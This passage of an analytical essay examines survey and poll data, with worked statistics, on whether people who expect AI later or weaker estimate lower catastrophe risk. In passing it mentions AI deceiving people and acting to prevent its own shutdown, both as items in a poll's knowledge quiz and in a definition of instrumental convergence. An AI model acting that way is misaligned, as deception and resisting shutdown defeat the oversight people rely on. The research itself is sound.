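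Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that skeptics are missing from the sample. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might not have responded because of their opinions. She considers that unlikely, and thinks the effect on the results would be small in any case. A rough calculation supports her view that the effect would be small. Since 85% of those contacted did not respond, these objectors would be about 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median is close to the 45th percentile of the answers received, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%.

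Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole sample, so that figure does not come from people who already worried about AI either. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest of theirs.

Missing skeptics could distort the estimated correlation between timelines and risk more than the median risk estimate. If a small group with late timelines and near-zero risk estimates declines to answer, the median barely changes. The correlation would be too weak, though, because the expected link would be easiest to see in those people.

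### How risk estimates changed as timelines shortened

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested this change among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found it statistically significant (p = .0001).

Risk estimates hardly changed. The median for the general question stayed at 5%, while the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. For the question about inability to control AI, the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. But among respondents who assumed HLMI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

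AI Impacts collected the next answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, summarizes the results. AI Impacts received responses from 2,052 people, about 10% of those it had invited, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The combined forecast for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and this time the median risk estimate rose from 5% to 10%.

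| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | General risk question, median | General risk question, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In December 2024, 51% did so across all three wordings combined. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about an eighth.

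The sizes of the two shifts do not fit a simple link between earlier AI and greater danger. Risk estimates barely changed when the forecast shifted by thirteen years, and rose slightly when it shifted by five. The table has no 2016 figure for the general question, but on the question that assumes HLMI, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The HLMI forecast moved fourteen years earlier between those surveys.

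The stable medians are weaker evidence than they may seem, however, because the general question has no deadline, so an earlier date for HLMI does not move more of the risk before a cut-off. An earlier date could raise the estimate indirectly, since, as Portfolio points out, it leaves developers and regulators less time to solve safety problems. The 2023 results are evidence against a strong indirect effect, and against the idea that researchers become frightened whenever AI impresses them. They provide almost no evidence about the direct effect of timelines on estimates with a near deadline, such as the risk by 2050.

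Timelines did not clearly move in one direction over the whole period. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for the automation of all occupations moved 28 years later. An analyst who relied on the second forecast would have expected worry to fall.

Each wave also had different respondents. The 2023 wave added venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the December 2024 wave, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples.

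Risk estimates vary much more within one wave than they change between waves. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey of researchers, apparently the same one, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He takes this as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. Capability beliefs account for the disagreement only if the people at 1% or less are the ones who expect HLMI late.

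### Why medians cannot settle the question

In the main text of their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report the researchers' dates and the researchers' risk estimates separately, without relating one person's date to the same person's estimate. Medians cannot fill that gap. Take five imaginary researchers whose dates stay the same while their risk estimates change places:

| Researcher | 50% chance of HLMI | Risk estimate if doubters worry less | Risk estimate if doubters worry more |
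|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 40% | 1% |
| B | 2038 | 15% | 2% |
| C | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
| D | 2070 | 2% | 15% |
| E | 2120 | 1% | 40% |

The median date is 2047 and the median risk estimate is 5% in both cases, but the relation between people's dates and their risk estimates is reversed. Trends have the same weakness, because even if a field as a whole moves its dates earlier and raises its risk estimates, the people who changed their dates may not be the ones who became more worried.

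Comparing subgroups is slightly closer to comparing individuals. In the 2016 wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The difference was smaller in 2023, when respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others. This group also gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, according to AI Impacts.

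The direction fits the direct explanation. But people who studied in Asia may differ from other respondents in their age, their employers, the news they read and how they use probabilities, and any of these could affect both answers. The pattern might also disappear within each region, if Asian respondents who give late dates are as worried as those who give early ones.

A much smaller poll from October 2026 also leaves it unclear whether researchers who expect weaker or later AI give lower risk estimates. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of work on AI, and the Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought that AGI already exists, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19%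 in three to five years, for a total of about 66%. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity in the next five years.

The respondents who expect AGI soon and those who find the risk plausible could be mostly the same people, but the overlap could also be as small as 30% of the sample, because 66 and 64 add up to 130. In that case, everyone who expects AGI later or not at all would find the risk plausible, compared with fewer than half of those who expect it soon. The respondents also don't divide neatly into believers and doubters. Just over half thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so quite a few of them must either expect that breakthrough soon or find the risk plausible without it.

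### Interviews and a survey of objections

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Maheen Shermohammed later analyzed the transcripts. The interviews covered the alignment problem, the argument that a highly capable system may pursue the goal its makers specified instead of the one they intended. Most of the researchers who accepted this argument expected AGI to arrive eventually, but many who expected AGI did not accept the argument.

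One would expect this if people regard AGI as necessary but not sufficient for the danger. It could also partly reflect how many interviewees expected AGI. About three-quarters said at some point that they did, so about three-quarters of those who accepted the argument would have expected AGI even if the two beliefs were unrelated.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 75 expect AGI, 50 accept the argument and 45 do both. Then 90% of those who accept the argument expect AGI, and 60% of those who expect AGI accept the argument. Both percentages count the same 45 people, and they differ only because more researchers expect AGI than accept the argument. A better measure of the link compares the 60% with the rate of acceptance among the 25 researchers who do not expect AGI, which is 20% (five people).

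Shermohammed's data consist of tags attached to what people said in conversational interviews. One person could have several tags, even for different timelines, because people hedged or changed their minds as they talked. Gates did not cover exactly the same topics with everyone, so a missing tag does not always mean that the person lacked the belief. Accepting the argument also does not imply a particular risk estimate, because a researcher may agree that misaligned goals are a real problem and still be confident that engineers will solve it.

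In his 2025 survey, the source of the contrast between Yampolskiy and LeCun, Severin Field asked 111 experts more directly about objections to AI safety. Of the experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Yet 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 19% of them must think both that AGI is too far off to worry about and that researchers should be concerned, since 42% and 77% add up to 119%. These views can be consistent. A person can expect a catastrophe from systems well short of AGI, for example if someone uses one to help make a weapon, or can think that a few specialists should work on a problem that others don't need to worry about.

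Between 19% and 42% of respondents both call AGI too distant and think researchers should be concerned. Calling AGI distant therefore does not always go with indifference, but the range leaves the strength of the link almost entirely open. If the overlap is 19%, about 45% of those who call AGI too distant think researchers should be concerned, compared with 100% of everyone else, which would be a very strong link in the expected direction. If the overlap is 42%, all of those who call AGI too distant think researchers should be concerned, compared with about 60% of everyone else, and the link runs the opposite way.

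The first item's wording, "too far away to worry about", also combines a belief about timing with a judgment about how much to worry, so people who are unconcerned for some other reason may agree with it just to express their lack of concern. A question that asked only for a date would avoid this.

The "timelines" Field reports are dates by which respondents want AGI, not dates by which they expect it. A researcher who fears AGI might expect it in 2030 but want it in 2100 or never. Any correlation between these dates and concern therefore probably reflects how dangerous respondents think AGI is, and it cannot be used to test whether people who expect AGI later are less worried.

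Field's clearest result on why participants disagree is that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all participants had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Similarly, AI Impacts' respondents who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher risk estimates.

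People who know the arguments about AI risk might give higher risk estimates for at least two reasons. The arguments may persuade them, or people who are already worried may read more about the subject. In either case, familiarity can make capability beliefs seem to affect risk estimates more than they do, because people who follow the AI safety debate also hear many arguments for short timelines.

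### A correlation among AI safety leaders

The most direct individual-level figure comes from a group very unlike the average AI researcher. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of AI safety leaders agreed to share their survey answers publicly. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI was 50% likely was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

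The correlation between the two answers was −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that people who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates. A straight-line relation between the answers accounts for about 6% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in either one. The other 94% must come from other beliefs, noise, or a relation that does not follow a straight line.

With so few people, even the direction is uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical:

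$$
z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = -0.255, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{56}} = 0.134 .
$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.517 to 0.007, which converts back to an approximate 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.01 for the correlation. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong link in the expected direction and, just barely, with no link.

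The interval accounts only for random sampling error among people like these participants, not for how they came to take part, which could distort the correlation in more than one way.

Safety leaders mostly agree about timelines. About half of the 59 put the year at which AGI becomes 50% likely somewhere between 2030 and 2035, whereas AI researchers' dates spread over many decades. When nearly everyone gives a similar date, the date cannot explain much of the difference in their risk estimates, even if it would matter a great deal in a more varied group. If people entered the sample only because of their timelines, and the relation is a straight line, a standard correction estimates the correlation in the wider population. With $k$ as the number of times more widely timelines are spread in that population,

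$$
r_{\text{wider}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}} .
$$

For $k = 2$, the correlation of −0.25 becomes −0.46. The assumptions are too simple to give a serious estimate for AI researchers in general, but the calculation shows how a moderate correlation could look weak among people who agree on dates.

People also become safety leaders because they are worried, and selecting people for worry can reverse the link between timelines and risk estimates as well as weaken it. Suppose that of 400 researchers, 200 expect AGI early and 200 expect it late. In the early group, 120 see a high risk, compared with 80 in the late group, so expecting AGI early goes with greater worry. Now suppose that a conference attracts everyone who either expects AGI early or sees a high risk. All 200 of the early group attend, but only the 80 worried members of the late group do. Among attendees, 60% of those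 who expect AGI early see a high risk, compared with 100% of those who expect it late. An analyst who surveyed only the attendees would conclude that late timelines make people more worried.

A real gathering would not select people so strictly, but the example shows why the correlation can be weak among safety leaders without being weak among researchers. The most relevant people, who expect AI to arrive late and give very low risk estimates, have little reason to attend.

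A common cause can produce the opposite error, a correlation between two beliefs when neither affects the other. Familiarity with AI safety arguments is an obvious candidate. If it correlated at 0.5 with risk estimates and at −0.5 with the expected year of AGI, and nothing else connected the two, they would correlate with each other at 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25, the same figure as among the safety leaders. The safety leaders are probably too alike in familiarity for it to explain their different views, but trust in theoretical arguments or a general tendency to expect rapid change could have the same effect.

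Safety leaders expect AGI earlier than ordinary researchers and give higher risk estimates, as the direct explanation predicts, but earlier timelines may not explain the whole gap. The leaders' median risk estimate is 25%, compared with the researchers' median of 10% in December 2024. The researchers' combined forecast already gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. If the typical researcher shares that forecast and sees no danger from weaker AI, raising the chance to 100% could at most double their risk estimate, to 20%. This calculation is only a rough guide because the two surveys defined the capability differently and set different time limits on the catastrophe, and comparing the two groups can't replace a better correlation.

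The answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would allow a much better test. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analyzing them. Nearly all respondents answered an extinction question, so most of the 1,714 people who gave a date for HLMI should also have given a risk estimate. The margin of error on a correlation would then be about ±0.05, compared with about ±0.25 for the safety leaders. An analyst would need to compare people who saw the same question wordings, because the 17-year difference between the two date formats would otherwise add noise. Respondents also reported how much they had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an analyst could check whether the link remains among people with similar familiarity.

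Because question wording was assigned at random, the survey can also help test whether expecting HLMI sooner raises risk estimates, without common causes confusing the result. Respondents who saw fixed probabilities gave much earlier dates for HLMI than those who saw fixed years, although the two groups should have been otherwise alike. If people base their answers to the later extinction question partly on the date they have in mind, the fixed-probabilities group should have given higher risk estimates. Equal estimates would be harder to interpret, because the format may change the date people write down without changing when they expect HLMI.

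## Whether members of the public who doubt AI worry less about catastrophe

A link between beliefs about AI capability and worry about catastrophe should be easier to see among the general public than among AI safety leaders, because public opinion varies widely on both. Pollsters have asked about both many times, but they usually publish separate totals for each question, which don't show whether the people who doubt AI are also the ones who worry less.

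In April 2023, for example, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and how likely it was to cause human extinction within 50 years. It estimated that 67% of adults thought superhuman AI was at least moderately likely, and 22% thought the same of extinction. So at least 45% thought superhuman AI was at least moderately likely but extinction was not. As in the Cybernews poll, it is harder to tell what the doubters thought, because anywhere from none to two-thirds of them could have considered extinction at least moderately likely. The totals in the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which covers a 2023 survey of Americans about AGI and catastrophic threats, have the same limitation.

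In the Rethink Priorities poll, older people were more skeptical that AI would surpass human intelligence and less likely to see any chance of extinction, as the direct explanation predicts. Women were also more skeptical than men about superhuman AI but, contrary to that explanation, they expected more harm from AI and were more in favor of pausing its development.

Rethink Priorities also compared people's beliefs with how much they worried about AI in daily life. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting more harm than good from AI, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years, and then by expecting superhuman AI. Belief in superhuman AI could still increase worry indirectly, by making extinction seem more likely. Everyday worry can also be about jobs or misinformation, so it is a poor substitute for a risk estimate.

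### What Swedes expect AI to do

A Swedish survey comes closer to comparing the two beliefs in the same people. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports answers from 1,026 adults, collected between June and October 2024. About 28% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, while 34% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control.

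More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than machines that can do every job, so at least 5 or 6% of the sample must have expected only the former. That is about one in six of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Their answers can be consistent, because a system could outwit people without being able to cut hair. But a person's doubts about full automation don't reliably indicate whether they fear losing control of AI.

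Among people who expected both developments, the dates they gave had a correlation of 0.70. Some of this probably reflects a general sense that AI will change everything soon or late, since the dates for every other pair of developments were also correlated, at between 0.37 and 0.59. One can roughly remove that general tendency by holding constant the date at which people expected major medical breakthroughs. With $x$ as the date for machines doing all jobs, $y$ as the date for uncontrollable superintelligence and $z$ as the date for medical breakthroughs,

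$$
r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.701 - 0.425 \times 0.419}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.425^2)(1 - 0.419^2)}} \approx 0.64 .
$$

Using the date for better living standards instead gives about 0.58. Both figures are approximate because each correlation comes from a slightly different set of respondents. Still, people seem to connect these two dates more closely than their general optimism about the speed of progress would suggest. However, this correlation excludes everyone who answered "never" to either question, and their doubts matter most here.

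Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their answers about five possible effects of AI: medical breakthroughs, better living standards, mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. Nearly all the optimists (47% of the sample) expected medical breakthroughs, and only 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Most of the ambivalent group (42% of the sample) also expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% of the sample were skeptics, who expected little from AI, good or bad.

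The skeptics were less worried than the ambivalent group, which fits the direct explanation. But they make up at most about a sixth of the Swedes who did not expect uncontrollable superintelligence. More than 60% of those Swedes were optimists, who expected AI to achieve important things and thought it would mostly go well. However, the grouping left out the question about AI doing all jobs, so an optimist could expect medical breakthroughs from AI and still doubt that it will ever match people at everything.

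A German survey also found only a weak relation between expectation and risk, although it compared topics rather than people. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collected ratings from 1,100 Germans on 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The correlation between how likely a statement seemed and how risky it seemed was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero with 71 statements. People thought criminals would probably misuse AI, which they considered very risky, and they were equally sure that AI would drive cars. Because the correlation was calculated from each statement's average ratings across all respondents, it could be zero even if everyone who expected more from AI was also more worried.

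### A poll that splits risk answers by knowledge of AI

The clearest breakdown comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette asked respondents which things on a list AI could already do and scored their answers. It then described superhuman AI and asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop it and whether various risks were good reasons not to.

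| Answer | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Superhuman AI will be developed | 77% | 66% | 54% |

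High scorers were more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI and to take extinction seriously. Low scorers may have been less willing to call anything a good reason, since they were also less enthusiastic about several benefits. But that can explain only part of the gap, because high scorers were on average 25 percentage points more likely to see the poll's six risks as good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and only 8 points more likely to see its six benefits as good reasons to develop it.

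Doubt about whether superhuman AI will arrive also probably doesn't explain the gap, because Bryson Gillette asked everyone to consider AI that already exceeded the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone who thinks such a system is impossible can still agree that extinction would be a good reason not to build it. The answers also aren't risk estimates, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may consider that a very good reason to stop.

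The score is a poor measure of how capable people believe AI is. To score high, respondents had to know that AI cannot yet feel genuine emotions or run a successful company, so someone who thought it could do everything would lose points. They also gained points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. These abilities are among the main reasons for fearing advanced AI, so part of the link between the score and worry comes from the choice of questions.

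People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert answered quite differently. Of this group, 36% thought superhuman AI would be prevented, compared with 23% of all adults, and Bryson Gillette found that their views generally resembled those of low scorers. Surveys that rely on self-rated knowledge, as the Swedish one did, may therefore measure confidence or enthusiasm more than understanding.

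### Education, politics and general anxiety

Education could explain the American pattern, since 53% of high scorers had a college degree, compared with 22% of low scorers. But its relation to worry varies between studies. In Sweden, more educated people were more likely to be optimists than to be in the worried, ambivalent group. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study in which people with more education saw AI as riskier. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction, education made no clear difference to whether they named AI. Education is therefore unlikely to produce a general link between doubt and low worry, although it may contribute to one in a particular poll.

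Politics is an even weaker explanation for the link. It would have to affect both beliefs, and in Bryson Gillette's poll 65% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans expected superhuman AI to be developed. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), who surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, also concluded that AI is not a polarized issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who studied 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy, describe AI as not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies.

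British voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often as a cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities treats this result cautiously because it has no immediate explanation for it. It suggests that many of these voters may have had room for a less obvious risk on their list of three because they were much less likely than others to name climate change.

The same limit of three answers makes the British poll a weak test of general anxiety. Someone who fears nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI has to leave one out, so naming one risk makes naming another less likely. After adjusting for this, Rethink Priorities found no association that it considered robust and interesting between AI and the other risks. It suggests asking people to rate every risk separately, which would be more likely to detect a general tendency to expect disaster.

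The Swedish data do show a tendency to expect bad outcomes from AI in particular. About 70% of the ambivalent group expected mass unemployment and 69% expected serious damage to democracy, compared with 21% and 14% of the optimists. If people answer each question based on an overall impression of AI as good or bad, their views on its future abilities may have little to do with whether they fear uncontrollable superintelligence.

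### Why experts can expect more from AI and worry less

Comparisons between experts and the public seem to contradict the direct explanation. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 study, which Pew's Eileen Yam discussed with 80,000 Hours, AI experts expected more from AI than the public did but were less worried, at least about jobs. 84% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of US adults, but only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 56% of the public.

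This does not mean that individuals who expect more from AI worry less. Experts also differ from the public in education, income and job security, and most have chosen to work on AI. The invented figures below show how such differences can hide a link within both groups.

| | Expect powerful AI | Worried, among those who expect it | Worried, among those who doubt it | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
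| 100 experts | 80 | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 members of the public | 40 | 70% | 45% | 55% |

Among both experts and the public, people who doubt AI's capabilities worry less. Experts are less worried overall because something other than their beliefs about AI capability makes them calmer. Someone who saw only the totals for each group would wrongly conclude that expecting powerful AI reassures people. Pew's figures on job losses could conceal the same pattern, and they are weak evidence about fear of extinction, which people may have for different reasons.

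### The reasons people give for rejecting extinction risk

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss describes the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed, grouped by theme. A comment could count under more than one theme.

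| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

About 22% to 27% of the comments described AI's capability as weak or a long way off, depending on how much the three themes about capability overlap. Between 51% and 59% cited other priorities or simply denied that AI would cause extinction. No two themes appeared together in more than 7.9% of comments, which sets the lower limit. Doubts about capability were therefore a common reason for rejecting the statement, but far from the main one.

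The true share of people who disagreed because they doubt AI's capability could be higher. Rethink Priorities counted only reasons that people wrote explicitly, so someone who wrote just that AI won't cause extinction was not counted as doubting its capability, even if that doubt was their reason. People may also not know why they disagree, and may make up a plausible reason when asked. They emphasized other priorities partly because the statement invited a comparison with nuclear war. A person could object to that comparison and still put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%.

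Many people who thought AI was not yet a threat considered its current weakness enough reason not to worry. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Others accepted that AI might become dangerous in a few years. If these were their real reasons, improvements in AI since 2023 should have changed some of their minds, and asking them again would be a good test. Some people who agreed with the statement may also doubt AI's current abilities. Rethink Priorities did not code their comments, so we can't tell from the coded reasons how much more common these doubts are among people who reject the statement.

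### Telling people that AI will arrive sooner

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes by changing people's expectations at random. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment with 2,440 US adults in March 2024, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations, and each group was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no date. Participants then reported how worried they were about losing jobs to AI, a much milder outcome than catastrophe.

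Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned. Together, the three messages raised concern about unemployment modestly compared with the control group. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 message raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found that date more believable. This does not show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because the messages could have had effects of similar size even though only one was statistically significant.

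The experiment is weak evidence against a link between timelines and worry, because the messages barely changed the date by which people expected automation. Suppose reading "2026" instead of "2060" makes a person expect automation two years sooner, and expecting it ten years sooner raises worry by 0.2 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of one point. The message would then raise worry by 0.04 points. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.11 points, so Menon and Zhang would probably have missed the effect. A stronger test would need to change people's expectations substantially, for example by letting them watch an AI system do their own work.

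In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median risk estimate rose after the talk, and people who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. Because the talk was about the danger itself, it could have persuaded people that AI will be more capable, that it will be harder to control, or simply that respectable people are worried. There was also no control group to rule out the possibility that some people gave higher answers just because they could tell what the speaker thought.

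### How the answer format changes small probabilities

Even a well-designed experiment needs a reliable way to record risk estimates, which is difficult. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 5% among those who answered in percentages. Among those who saw example odds and answered in the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Either the examples or the answer format could have caused the drop, since the two versions differed in both.

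A percentage scale makes it awkward to report a very small number. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible may write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Some of the people who gave that answer may have meant one in a hundred, and others one in a billion. Showing people example odds can instead make estimates too low, if those with no number in mind pick one similar to the examples.

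The effect on a comparison between doubters and believers depends on the method of comparison. Suppose a doubter thinks the risk is one in a million and a believer thinks it is 10%. If the doubter writes 1%, the ratio between their answers shrinks from 100,000 to 10, but the believer's answer is still higher. A correlation based on the order of people's answers would therefore be distorted much less than a comparison of ratios. Questions with verbal answers avoid tiny numbers, but two people who both choose "moderately likely" may have very different probabilities in mind.

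Whether a question asks for percentages or odds probably matters less for people who have thought about the subject. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect on the public but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities, so a change of format should confuse them less.

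## What the 2022 forecasting tournament found about capability and risk

Unlike polls, which mostly record first impressions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its 169 participants months to think. Participants forecast both AI progress and AI catastrophe. They almost certainly comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses these counts, but it also reports AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which is more than the 80 it lists. About 30 of the experts answered the AI risk questions as specialists in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, existential risk in general or similar subjects.

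### How the tournament worked

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments, and the organizers gave prizes for good written reasons to encourage participants to improve one another's forecasts.

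Because forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Their scores depended only on how close those predictions were, so their own extinction estimates had no effect.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar considers it plausible that this skill correlates with general accuracy, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. But experts with low estimates probably also guess low for other people, which would improve their scores because superforecasters' estimates were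 low. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

### Risk estimates beside capability forecasts

The table shows the median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters for AI-caused catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years), AI-caused extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) and AGI. For AGI, they forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that it exists.

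| By | Catastrophe: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | AGI: AI experts | AGI: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 9% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 46% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% | 87% | 74.8% |

The AI experts expected faster progress on every AI question discussed here. Their median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2035. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) also reports that the AI experts' median date for a single "advanced AI" system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. This system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in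 many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly.

These differences are in the direction that the direct explanation predicts. We can see how much of the risk gap they could account for by dividing the ratio between the groups' risk estimates by the ratio between their AGI forecasts. The result would be about 1 if only AGI could cause the catastrophe and the groups disagreed only about whether AGI will arrive in time.

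| By | Ratio on AGI | Ratio on catastrophe | Catastrophe ratio left over | Ratio on extinction | Extinction ratio left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 | 35 | 3.9 | 200 | 22 |
| 2050 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 37 | 16 |
| 2100 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

The groups' risk estimates and AGI forecasts both differ most for 2030 and least for 2100. For catastrophe, the AGI forecasts account for nearly all of the narrowing in the risk estimates, but after accounting for them, a three- to fivefold difference remains at every deadline. AGI timelines therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement about risk for near deadlines and very little of it for 2100. The extinction estimates fit this pattern less well, partly because the superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, and answers that small may depend heavily on the answer format.

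Dividing by the AGI forecast for 2100 doesn't account for when AI arrives, and AI that arrives earlier has more years in which to cause a disaster. Advanced AI would have 54 years before 2100 if it arrived in 2046, and 40 years if it arrived in 2060. At the same small risk per year, the earlier date would make the total risk about 1.35 times as high, which is also far less than the eightfold difference in extinction forecasts.

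The main weakness of this calculation is that only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, while about 30 answered the risk questions. When Hadshar includes experts from other fields, the median for AGI by 2030 falls from 9% to 3%, which would leave much more of the 2030 gap unexplained. The figures for 2050 and 2100 hardly change.

### How the answers change with the definition of AGI

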